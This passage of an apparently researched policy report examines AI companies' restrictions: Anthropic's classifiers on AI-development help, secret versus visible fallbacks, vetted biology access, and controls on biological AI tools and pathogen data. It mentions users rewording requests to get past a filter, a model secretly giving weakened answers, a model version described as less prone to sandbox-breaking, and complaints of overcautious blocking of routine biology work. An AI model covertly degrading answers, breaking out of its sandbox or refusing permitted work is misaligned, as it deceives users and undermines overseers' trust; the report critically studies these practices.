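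The argument for secrecy is sound but incomplete. Some users reported rewording harmless interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) until the filter let it through, though thezvi suspects most were joking. But secrecy works much better for some kinds of help than for others. A rival who asks for faster chip software can run the answer and time it, and would soon discover a hidden limit. Advice on training a large model may take weeks and a great deal of money to check, so secrecy is most effective there, but innocent users who get weakened advice also lose the most.

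Anthropic's other choices also count against the defence. It used visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, where it feared catastrophic misuse, and accepted a great many false positives as a result. If the danger of probing justified hiding a safeguard, it would justify hiding those safeguards at least as strongly. One likely explanation for the difference is that a broad filter on AI development would have annoyed programmers, who are among Anthropic's most important customers. The company gave only the general reason that it wanted to release Fable quickly with few false positives.

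A narrower limit doesn't necessarily do less harm, because people it doesn't affect may still worry about it. In an example from thezvi, hidden limits affect 0.03% of requests but make users anxious about 3%, while visible limits affect 0.3%. Suppose a weaker answer does 1 unit of harm, whether or not the user knows about it, and each worry does w units, such as the time someone spends checking a suspicious answer. Per 100 requests, the visible limit does 0.3 units of harm and the hidden one does 0.03 + 3w, so the visible limit does less harm whenever w is above 0.09.

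So even a limit that affects ten times as many requests does less damage if each worry is more than about a tenth as harmful as a fallback. These numbers are guesses, and the worry would probably fade if no one ever found a weakened answer.

Anthropic warned in June that making the classifier visible would mean more false positives for a while. By September 2026, according to the developer guide, AI development was one of three categories in which Anthropic measured few false positives. This suggests that the company could make a visible classifier reasonably precise within about three months. The evidence is weak, because Anthropic gives no numbers and describes its measurements in two ways. The developer guide refers to low volumes of false positives, while the user help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* refers to low rates.

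As with the session averages for biology, a low volume of flags can hide a high error rate among them. If the system flags 300 of a million requests and half of those flags are wrong, the mistakes are only 0.015% of all traffic.

Anthropic also tries to discourage probing by charging for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything. The charge applies if the reason for refusal is biology, AI development or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 test requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100, which wouldn't deter a rival laboratory. The charge also falls on harmless users, whom the company can't tell apart from attackers. A developer who submits 100,000 tokens of harmless code and is refused pays $1.

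### What companies could disclose

A company can tell users when it has restricted the help they get without publishing the classifier's exact cut-off score or training examples, which an attacker would want. Users mainly need to know that a restriction was applied, so openness and security conflict less than Anthropic's original defence implied.

| Form of disclosure | What it would let people do | What Anthropic provides for AI development |
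|---|---|---|
| Notice at the time | Discount the answer or use another model | A notice in its apps and a label naming the model that answered; a refusal code for developers |
| Category | See which rule applied | Yes, as "frontier_llm" |
| Reason | Correct a misunderstanding | A short general explanation |
| Error rates | Judge whether the limit is too broad or too weak | No figures |
| Appeal | Get a wrong decision changed | A feedback button and an appeal form |
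| Outside audit | Check the company's account | None mentioned in the card's section on these safeguards |

Anthropic does well on the first two. Its apps show users when a conversation has switched models, and developers who connect to Claude through their own software can read the category of each refusal. However, after a fallback to a weaker model, the system may send later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. Those later answers lack the marker that normally shows a change of model, but a developer's software can still detect the switch from the model name and usage record included with each answer.

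The explanations are less useful because they name only the general subject, which doesn't help the user find what triggered the block. The classifiers scan everything the model reads, including files, web pages and memories of earlier conversations, so the trigger may be something the user never typed. Pointing to the passage that triggered the block would help honest users a great deal, but it would also help attackers, and Anthropic's worry about probing is more convincing here.

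The largest gap is the lack of error rates. A useful report would give both the share of harmless AI research that the classifier flags and the share of its flags that are wrong, since either can be low while the other is very high. It would also give the share of prohibited requests that the classifier misses. Publishing these figures would not show an attacker how to word a request.

Anthropic invites users to report mistakes through its apps and gives developers a form, but it presents these reports mainly as a way to tune the classifiers. A proper appeal would also give the person an answer, with reasons, by a set deadline. This matters most to researchers whose ordinary work keeps triggering the same filter.

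Limits on AI-development help would be easier for outsiders to audit than limits on biology help. Auditors could give the same training and chip-design tasks to the model with and without the safeguard and compare the results. They wouldn't have to read customers' conversations or handle dangerous material. This comparison is also the only reliable way for outsiders to confirm that a company isn't secretly weakening answers, because they can't otherwise see whether it has kept a promise to stop.

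Anthropic has meanwhile extended the visible limits. According to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for AI development and falls back to Opus 5, which has none for that subject. The limits on Fable now cover writing kernels, the small programs that run a model's core calculations, for certain non-standard chips. This fits the aim of denying help to foreign chipmakers better than the June examples did. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

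Other companies also restrict this work, at least on paper. Anthropic says that bans on using a model to build competing ones are standard across the industry. It appears to be the only large developer that has publicly described a classifier to enforce such a ban. This doesn't show that its rivals have none, since a company that secretly weakened answers would look the same from the outside as one that didn't. Users found out about Anthropic's plan because Anthropic disclosed it. Voluntary disclosure is easily discouraged, and other companies may have learned from the protests to disclose less.

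Researchers affected by Anthropic's visible limits have few options. The company runs verification programmes that loosen its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but its help pages list none for AI development. An academic who studies how to train models can report a wrongful block or accept the weaker model, but can't apply for an exemption.

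## Vetted-access programmes and who is left out

Biologists whose work sets off a safeguard can apply for an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic run vetted-access programmes for life scientists, and both rely heavily on the applicant's institution to decide whom to trust. An American drug company can meet the published rules fairly easily. A university laboratory in another country faces more obstacles, and a researcher without an institution can hardly apply.

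### What the programmes require and unlock

OpenAI has three access arrangements for biology. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program allows models to give institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas. Institutions that already have a service agreement can ask their account representative for an application. The second is a public form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for organisations that want to use OpenAI's ordinary models for biological work. The third covers GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life-science research released in April 2026. Particle.news' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-Rosalind, a Biology Model for Early-Stage Research* describes it as a preview for approved US customers, who can use it to review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments.

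Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by early September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On September 17, Anthropic announced two kinds of grant. A Standard Use grant covers a team, while a High-risk Use grant covers a single project. A US government review further limits High-risk Use of the strongest model.

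| | OpenAI: Special Access | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Organisations, through someone with authority to sign | US organisations, at launch | Organisations doing biomedical research |
| What the company checks | Biosafety, security and intended use | Identity, affiliation, purpose and internal controls | Location and eligibility for trusted access | The organisation and its planned work |
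| What approval unlocks | More detailed dual-use answers | Ordinary models for approved biology work | A model built for life-science research | Looser biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| How long it lasts | No set term | No set term; OpenAI can end it at any time | For the preview | High-risk Use lasts for one project |
| Monitoring | OpenAI watches closely for abuse | The customer oversees its users and reports misuse within 24 hours | OpenAI controls availability tightly | Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default |
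| Appeal | None on the programme's page | None in the terms | None reported at launch | None on the Mythos 5.2 product page |

Approved users still face some blocks. OpenAI still stops answers associated with weapons, and Anthropic keeps its safeguards on other subjects. The Trusted Access terms limit customers to the work in their approved application, although the permitted kinds of work range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

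The same terms give customers little security. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion without a refund, demand more documents at any time, and change the terms by posting a new version on its website. A doctoral project lasts for years, so a student who relies on this kind of access risks losing it partway through, even if OpenAI rarely uses these powers.

It is also hard to know how much approval helps, because neither company appears to have published figures for how far blocks in biology fall once it approves a customer. Anthropic has published such figures for cybersecurity, where its programme has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the company's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attempts at complex cyber operations. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt.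 In the lowest tier they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. In the middle tier they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

The lowest tier is for defensive work, so it ought to block much of what that test involves. But the result shows that a customer can be approved and still have a particular task almost completely blocked. The difference between Standard Use and High-risk Use in biology could be just as large.

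### A drug company in the United States

A drug company designing a protein to bind to a target on tumour cells could benefit greatly from access to Mythos. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed for 12 targets, and nearly half of them bound, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. A company that needs ten working proteins would have to make about 20 designs at the higher rate and between 67 and 100 at the usual one.

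This company can apply to every programme in the table. It has lawyers to sign the terms, a security team to manage insider risk (misuse by its own staff), and probably an account representative at OpenAI. The published rules could stop it only if its project comes close to weapons work or needs a High-risk Use grant.

A drug company may worry more about confidentiality than eligibility, because it would normally have to let Anthropic store its unpublished work for 30 days. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps conversations in the customer's own cloud storage while automated safety checks run on them. Until that system is available, some customers of the cybersecurity programme who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists on its product page, though its *API and data retention* allows the company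 to authorise exceptions.

### A university virologist in another country

Virologists outside the United States face national limits, even in countries where both companies sell their services. AI Directory's *OpenAI announces GPT-Rosalind biology-focused AI model* reports that only US-based organisations could apply for the model at launch, and that OpenAI cited concerns about harmful uses such as making a virus more infectious. A national limit is a crude response to that danger, because it excludes every legitimate virologist abroad but still lets a would-be misuser at an American organisation apply.

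In May 2026, OpenAI opened another route by offering trusted developers of defences against biological threats sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that US federal agencies also get early access. According to the software company Bind, academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated organisations anywhere in the world can apply for sponsorship. A virologist building a tool to detect outbreaks might get access this way, but one studying how a virus enters cells probably wouldn't.

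OpenAI's Trusted Access form has no country rule, so it may be the virologist's best chance. In the OpenAI forum post *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, the user csernab complained that the company's tools had been blocking ordinary work such as debugging code and summarising results, especially since GPT-5.6. csernab thought that Trusted Access was available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to get. The published terms support only the claim that it is hard for individuals to get.

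The virologist can't sign those terms alone, though. Someone with authority over the university's affairs has to vouch for the information in the application. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. The university must cover OpenAI's costs if third parties bring claims over use of its access that breaches the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. None of these demands is outrageous, but a university's lawyers could take a long time over them, and the virologist may have trouble persuading anyone to start the review.

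Anthropic's national limit has become less clear. In early September 2026 the company offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to add partners in other countries. By November, it was inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2 and no longer mentioned nationality on its product page. However, work on dangerous pathogens would presumably need a High-risk Use grant. The US government's review, over which a foreign university has little influence, limits those grants on the strongest model.

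Vetted access to a less capable model could be nearly as useful. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on Anthropic's protein-design test, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. For that kind of work, at least, looser safeguards matter much more than having the best model. So a virologist whom the government's review keeps off Mythos might lose little if Anthropic loosened the safeguards on Opus enough.

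### A researcher without an institution

An experienced computational biologist who has left a university and works alone from home has a much harder time getting access. OpenAI's Special Access requires a service agreement, and its Trusted Access programme requires an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Forming a one-person company wouldn't help, because one person can't separate duties between staff or report misconduct anonymously.

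OpenAI's permitted uses include "life-sciences diligence", the research investors do before putting money into a biotechnology company. An investment firm could therefore meet requirements that an experienced biologist working alone can't.

Anthropic's position is less definite. In September the company described Mythos as a model for vetted individuals as well as organisations, and said it planned to open the life-science programme to the broader community. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, invites organisations to apply, and Standard Use grants are for teams, so a researcher who belongs to neither would need an exception.

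Anthropic treats independent researchers better in cybersecurity than in biology. According to Help Net Security, individuals with a record of reporting software vulnerabilities may qualify for the lowest tier, which covers incident investigation and malware analysis. They can't get the middle tier, which allows simulated attacks. Anthropic could do something similar in biology by accepting published papers, biosafety training or a reference from a qualified colleague instead of vulnerability reports. It could start with work done entirely on a computer.

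### Whether an institution makes research safer

AI companies have good reasons to ask about an applicant's institution. A university can supervise laboratory work, and its biosafety committee can stop an experiment. If something goes wrong, the company knows whom to contact. Checking one organisation also takes much less work than checking each of its scientists, provided the organisation keeps track of who uses the access.

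But an institution's approval is weak evidence that a project is harmless, particularly if the institution itself wants to do harm. The mosquito-borne virus project that Anthropic's classifier blocked, for example, was planned for a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask a model outright for a biological weapon, and that the danger comes from many small pieces of specialised help (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). A reviewer who mainly checks the applicant's employer won't see those.

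If Chan and colleagues are right that organised groups can do more with AI's help than lone actors can, the affiliation rule excludes many people who couldn't do much harm and admits some who could. The rule makes more sense as a way to ensure that someone is responsible for the work. If that is the aim, an outside body such as a professional society could take responsibility for independent researchers.

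### Cheap access and restricted abilities

AI companies now give away a lot to academics, which is the obvious evidence against King's worry about concentrated scientific power. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 places on a one-year plan, with standard seats free and heavier use at $15 a month. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and institutions* (2026) lists 20 partner organisations around the world and reports support for hundreds of projects. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a smaller scheme for research on the social effects and responsible use of AI.

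| Offer | Who can get it | What it provides | Does it unlock restricted biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Heads of academic or nonprofit research groups, who can add their staff | Free or $15-a-month seats for a year | No |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | Any researcher may apply | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | No |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic and other research organisations, and some nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months | No |
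| OpenAI's life-science plugin for Codex | Broadly available | Free links to more than 50 tools and data sources | No |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Trusted developers of biological defences | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind | Yes |

These offers remove much of the cost of using a strong model for physicists and climate scientists, and the biology safeguards hardly affect their work. In those fields, the programmes are good evidence against the claim that only rich institutions benefit.

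Biologists with free seats get much less. When Anthropic announced the 10,000 seats, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would "still be limited to our Opus-class models" for now. The credits don't help either, because that scheme doesn't give applicants access to non-public models. Fable has since become less restrictive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 40% fewer biology blocks in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.2 still sends most biology research tasks to Opus 5.

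These biologists cannot use Mythos because they lack permission, which the companies give mainly to organisations that can complete their checks. Price is not the obstacle, since Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $40 per million tokens of output. A $50,000 grant would pay for 1.25 billion tokens, far more than most laboratories could read.

The credit scheme also favours established researchers. Anyone may apply, but Anthropic counts attachment to a research institution as part of an application's scientific merit, which puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. Under Anthropic's rules, decisions on who gets credits are "final and binding". Independent researchers cannot get the seats at all, because only the head of a research group can register.

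Paperwork affects small groups more than large ones, even when the rules are the same for everyone. Suppose an application and the controls it requires take 100 hours of staff time. That is 12 minutes per scientist at a company with 500 scientists, but 20 hours per scientist at a laboratory with five. The laboratory may sensibly decide that the stronger model isn't worth the time.

Unequal access to a restricted model also makes research that used it harder to check. If a vetted company publishes an analysis that depended on Mythos, a laboratory without access can read the paper and test the final molecule, but it can't repeat the steps that produced the design. Publishing the prompts and code would help somewhat. Merton's norms would call for more, such as short-term access for anyone who wants to reproduce a published result, but none of the programmes' published rules mention this.

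The claim that access is unequal is therefore too broad for science as a whole but largely right for the restricted parts of biology. Rosalind Biodefense is the main exception, since it offers a restricted model for free and, according to Bind, across borders. But it serves only people who build defences, so it doesn't help most academic biologists.

### What the companies don't count

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many life scientists have applied for vetted access, how many it approved, or how long they waited. Anthropic gives figures for its free seats and partner organisations, but has mentioned only the "first participants" among the people it allows to do restricted biology.

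For cybersecurity, Anthropic at least aims to answer applications for the lowest tier within a few days, and it says that reviews for the middle tier may take a few weeks. Organisations that qualify get the lower tier while they wait. Biologists would benefit from a similar arrangement, particularly during an outbreak, when a laboratory could begin with routine analysis while the company checked its riskier requests. However, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how often it meets its target times.

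A programme can have a high approval rate and still be unfair, because the rate leaves out scientists who weren't allowed to apply. Suppose 1,000 scientists have a good use for a restricted model, of whom 300 work at American organisations, 600 at foreign universities and 100 independently. If only those at American organisations can apply and the company approves 270 of them, its approval rate is 90%, but only 27% of the scientists with a good use for the model get access. Alongside the approval rate, a useful report would break down approvals by country and type of institution, and count the people who started an application and found that they weren't eligible.

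### Anthropic as a reviewer and a competitor

Anthropic decides which biologists may use its strongest model, and it also does its own biology research. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* describes a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who heads the company's life-science work, confirmed in September 2026 that it exists. A spokesperson later said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery.

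Anthropic's Kauderer-Abrams has announced pre-clinical drug programmes, meaning research before any trials in people, for neglected diseases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026). Anthropic also bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, sits on Anthropic's board.

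Drug companies are also important customers. Qubit's *Biológiai kísérletekre alkalmas laboratóriumot nyitott az Anthropic, ahol az AI ötleteit tesztelhetik* (2026) names Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk among them. Even Anthropic's page for its discounted academic plan, *Claude Team plan for scientists*, includes praise from executives at AstraZeneca and Genmab.

These roles create several conflicts of interest. Anthropic earns far more from a drug company than from a laboratory with free seats, so it has a reason to handle the drug company's application first. An academic who applies for a High-risk Use grant presumably has to describe the project to a company that may be working on the same disease. After approval, a month of the academic's conversations stays on Anthropic's systems. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has favoured a customer or exploited an applicant's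 ideas, but outsiders have no figures on approvals and would have little chance of noticing if it had.

Anthropic has taken some care to avoid competing with its customers. Qubit reports that the company isn't running clinical trials for now, partly for that reason, and it has chosen diseases that drug companies find financially unattractive. Choosing those diseases protects drug companies but does little for universities and nonprofits, which do much of the research on neglected diseases. They are the applicants most likely to work on the same problems as Anthropic, and they have less bargaining power than a large customer.

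Running a laboratory could also make Anthropic a better reviewer, because its staff can see what ordinary biology looks like and notice when a safeguard blocks something routine. This helps only if they work under the same safeguards as outside scientists at least some of the time, because staff who always use an unrestricted model won't encounter the blocks that applicants complain about.

The government's role in the programme is only a partial check. Its officials may catch a dangerous project that Anthropic would have approved, but they have no obvious reason to ask whether a small laboratory's application was considered fairly. They may also care more about keeping America's lead in biotechnology than about access for scientists abroad.

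Scientific journals have a similar problem when a researcher reviews a rival's paper, and they commonly require reviewers to declare competing interests. Anthropic could keep the people who work on its own drug programmes away from applications and stored conversations, and let outside scientists hear appeals. Those scientists could also check whether groups working on the same diseases as Anthropic wait longer or are refused more often than others.

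## Restrictions on specialised biology models and data

Anthropic can vet biologists because Mythos runs on computers the company controls. Most biological design tools, such as models that predict a protein's shape, have no one controlling access to them. University groups build most of these tools, often publish the code and data, and rarely have staff to check who uses them. Unlike the company programmes, restrictions on these tools would change how academic biologists publish their own work.

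### Why open science depends on these tools

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. About 58% came with open code for running the model, 46% with open training data and 23% with open weights. Only 3.8% were available solely through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's computer.

Scientists use this openness to check and build on each other's results. About one in five of the models in the survey started from an existing model, and 58 started from versions of one protein model, ESM-2. If its developer had kept ESM-2 private, many of the groups that built on it would have needed permission to use it or an expensive training run of their own.

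Publishing rules also favour openness. Most journals and many funders require authors to release their data and tools, according to Carter and Butchello's 2026 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Some developers they interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. Careers depend on openness too. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees recalls that it took years to get them to value open-source software, and doubts that most committees would give any credit for a tool released only to vetted users.

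Companies are often less open. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. It restricts another tool, AlphaProteo, to selected researchers.

### What the surveys of safeguards counted

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three figures, from two separate studies, that people often use to argue for restrictions. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

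The 3% figure apparently comes from a 2025 survey by Epoch AI. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reports that fewer than 3% of over 360 models had safeguards (data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals or access controls). The figure in Epoch AI's newer survey is 3.2%, but that includes general language models such as GPT-5.2. Safeguards were present in 95% of the most advanced language models, but in only 1.4% (about 17) of the other models.

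These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because many of the tools don't need a safeguard. For example, a model that predicts whether a drug molecule will bind to a human protein would be of little help in starting a pandemic. The survey may also have missed some safeguards. An AI system extracted the information from published papers, and people then checked every model for which it reported a safeguard, but not all of those for which it reported none.

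The other two figures come from the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 of the most advanced for assessment. They scored each one for misuse-relevant capabilities and for maturity and availability, then combined the scores. The capability score came from a rubric listing ways someone might misuse each kind of tool.

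RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed a case-by-case follow-up. The 61.5% is therefore eight tools out of 13, and reclassifying one tool would move it by almost eight percentage points. The 23% applies only to tools chosen for being advanced, so it is little guide to the other thousand or so.

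Availability was also part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than a closed one with the same abilities. Some of the overlap between "dangerous" and "open source" therefore comes from the scoring method. More usefully, Chan and colleagues report from the same index that misuse-relevant capability and accessibility were uncorrelated. Developers of the more worrying tools evidently weren't restricting access any more than other developers were.

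The index was meant to pick out tools for deeper testing, so a Red rating doesn't show that anyone could use the tool to cause harm. Outsiders can't check the ratings either, because the index doesn't name the tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. RAND plans to publish summaries on a public website but share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments. Epoch AI likewise removed the safeguard information from its public database and shares it on request. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the most dangerous unprotected tools, but scientists are being asked to accept restrictions based on evidence that most of them can't examine.

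### NTI's plan for managed access

Carter and Butchello propose that developers match access to risk. Their framework has four risk levels and distinguishes downloading a model from using it through an API, because the developer can monitor API use and withdraw access later.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
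| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

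The level depends on what a tool could contribute to misuse, but developers should consider a higher level if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything known in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

Suppose a university laboratory has built the level 3 tool, which designs versions of adeno-associated virus. Doctors use this virus to carry gene therapies into cells. Many patients can't have the treatment now because they already have antibodies that would stop it, so a version that avoids those antibodies could help them. Avoiding immunity would also make a dangerous virus worse, but this model is unlikely to work for other viruses, so NTI puts it at level 3 instead of level 4.

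A hospital researcher who wants to try the tool through the API gives an email address or phone number, and the laboratory checks for a link to a relevant institution or group. To download the weights, the researcher must also give a reason. The laboratory confirms their identity by video call or official document, and looks for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. The licence forbids passing the model on. A journal reviewer who wants to test the published claims would go through the same checks, and NTI wants developers to accept reproducing a result as a legitimate reason whenever possible.

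If 300 people a year ask to download the model and each check takes 40 minutes, the laboratory spends 200 hours a year on checks, or about five working weeks. It must also pay for the API's computers and keep the service running after the student who built it leaves. To reduce this burden, Carter and Butchello suggest that funders pay for shared platforms. These would save work, but the interviewees foresaw problems with trust. Foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government, and some researchers might not want to identify themselves for fear that their subject would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

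NTI's second principle is to balance security against equitable access. Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The framework therefore accepts membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation of an affiliation, in place of a university email address. That would suit an independent biologist much better than OpenAI's requirement for an institution's signature. *Know your scientist* proposes a system closer to OpenAI's, in which research institutions vouch for their own staff. It would be quicker to run but would have the bias that NTI is trying to avoid.

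An API can also make access more equal. A laboratory without powerful computers or a skilled programmer may be unable to use a free download, but could use the same model through a website. This benefit is a reason to offer an API alongside the download, but not to replace the download.

Level 2 is the hardest part of the framework to defend. A general protein model such as ESM-2 would probably belong there or higher, so only people who passed a check could download it. Thousands of harmless projects would face a small delay, and the benefit is doubtful because ESM-2 is already on computers all over the world. Restrictions are easier to defend at levels 3 and 4, where NTI expects fewer tools.

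### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Some developers of biology models filter their training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. The company EvolutionaryScale also removed some viral data from the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3.

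According to Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the missing data made Evo 2 worse both at modelling human viruses' genomes and at predicting how changes would affect those viruses. ESM3 also did noticeably worse on tests about viruses after its developers removed viral proteins. These results are good evidence that data exclusion works on the model as released. But it also makes the model less useful to scientists trying to anticipate the next variant of a human virus, who need the same predictions.

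Leaving data out of training is not a very durable protection once people can download the weights, since researchers have already restored some of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further. Chan and colleagues describe the restored ability as modest, and nobody seems to have shown that a model retrained in this way is as good as one that had the data from the start.

Data exclusion still stops people who lack the skill, data or computers to undo it, including harmless users. A well-equipped virology group can restore the missing ability for its own research, while a small public health laboratory may have to work without it. The capable misusers who most worry biosecurity experts are also likely to be able to restore it.

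The danger remains partly hypothetical. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. However, scientists have used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses worked. Zakaria warns that connecting biological tools to general AI agents could make them easier to misuse, because the agent does some of the planning the user would otherwise have to do. The difficulty of using these tools is therefore becoming a less reliable safeguard.

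### Controlling new pathogen data

If excluded data can be put back, another option is to control the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes this. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed a general call to prevent the misuse of biological AI, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, but the detailed plan has only 12 authors.

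*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, sets out the details. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | Newly created data | Control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | None required |
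| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who used the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, including how they move between species | Confirmed identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious, severe or hard to treat | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Altered human viruses with pandemic potential that are more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

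At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. The system would prevent anyone who trained a model there on highly hazardous data from taking out the weights.

An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as people with government grants. As proposed, this system would give scientists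 more protection than OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes, which guarantee neither a deadline nor an appeal.

The authors think control is feasible because the most sensitive data are scarce. Anyone can copy code or rent computers, but finding out how a change to a virus affects its behaviour takes a laboratory, money and expertise. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies the scarcity of such functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. According to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, notes to an interview with two of the authors, most of the high-level data come from the United States, so American rules could cover much of the supply. Epoch AI finds that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on data than on computing power.

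The argument has weak points. The plan covers only new data, so it does nothing about the many viral sequences already public. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and that the plan's levels would need revising if models can generalise well enough from such data. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for genome models, found that training on many different species helped models capture viral patterns more than increasing their size did. This supports the view that data matter, but it also suggests that models can learn useful things about viruses from data that aren't about dangerous viruses. The scarcity of data may also not last, since automated laboratories are making experiments cheaper.

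The plan's effects will depend heavily on its definitions. Level 1 covers every new plant virus sequence, which is a lot of data for a plan intended to be narrow. Level 3 covers data on immune evasion from viral families that can make people ill. The adeno-associated virus in the gene-therapy example isn't known to cause disease, but it belongs to the same family as a virus that gives children a rash. If the rule defines data by viral family, harmless gene-therapy data could have to be kept in a secure environment unless the Board made an exception.

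Outbreaks are the most serious test of the plan. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. The plan would lift restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. To lift restrictions by then, an expert panel would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew how large it was.

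The genome would have been at level 1, so vaccine designers could probably have had it quickly. Studies of how mutations affected infection and immunity would have been at level 3 or 4, and delayed access to them could have slowed work on variants and treatments. To reduce this risk, the controls could be lifted automatically when a health agency reports a new virus spreading among people, and the panel could reimpose them afterwards.

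### Reproducing results and sharing access

Reviewers may be able to judge a new technique from its code alone, and outsiders can use an API to try the model on their own examples. But they need to see the training data to find out whether a model did well only because that data included the test examples. Restricting the data therefore hinders one of the most important checks in machine learning.

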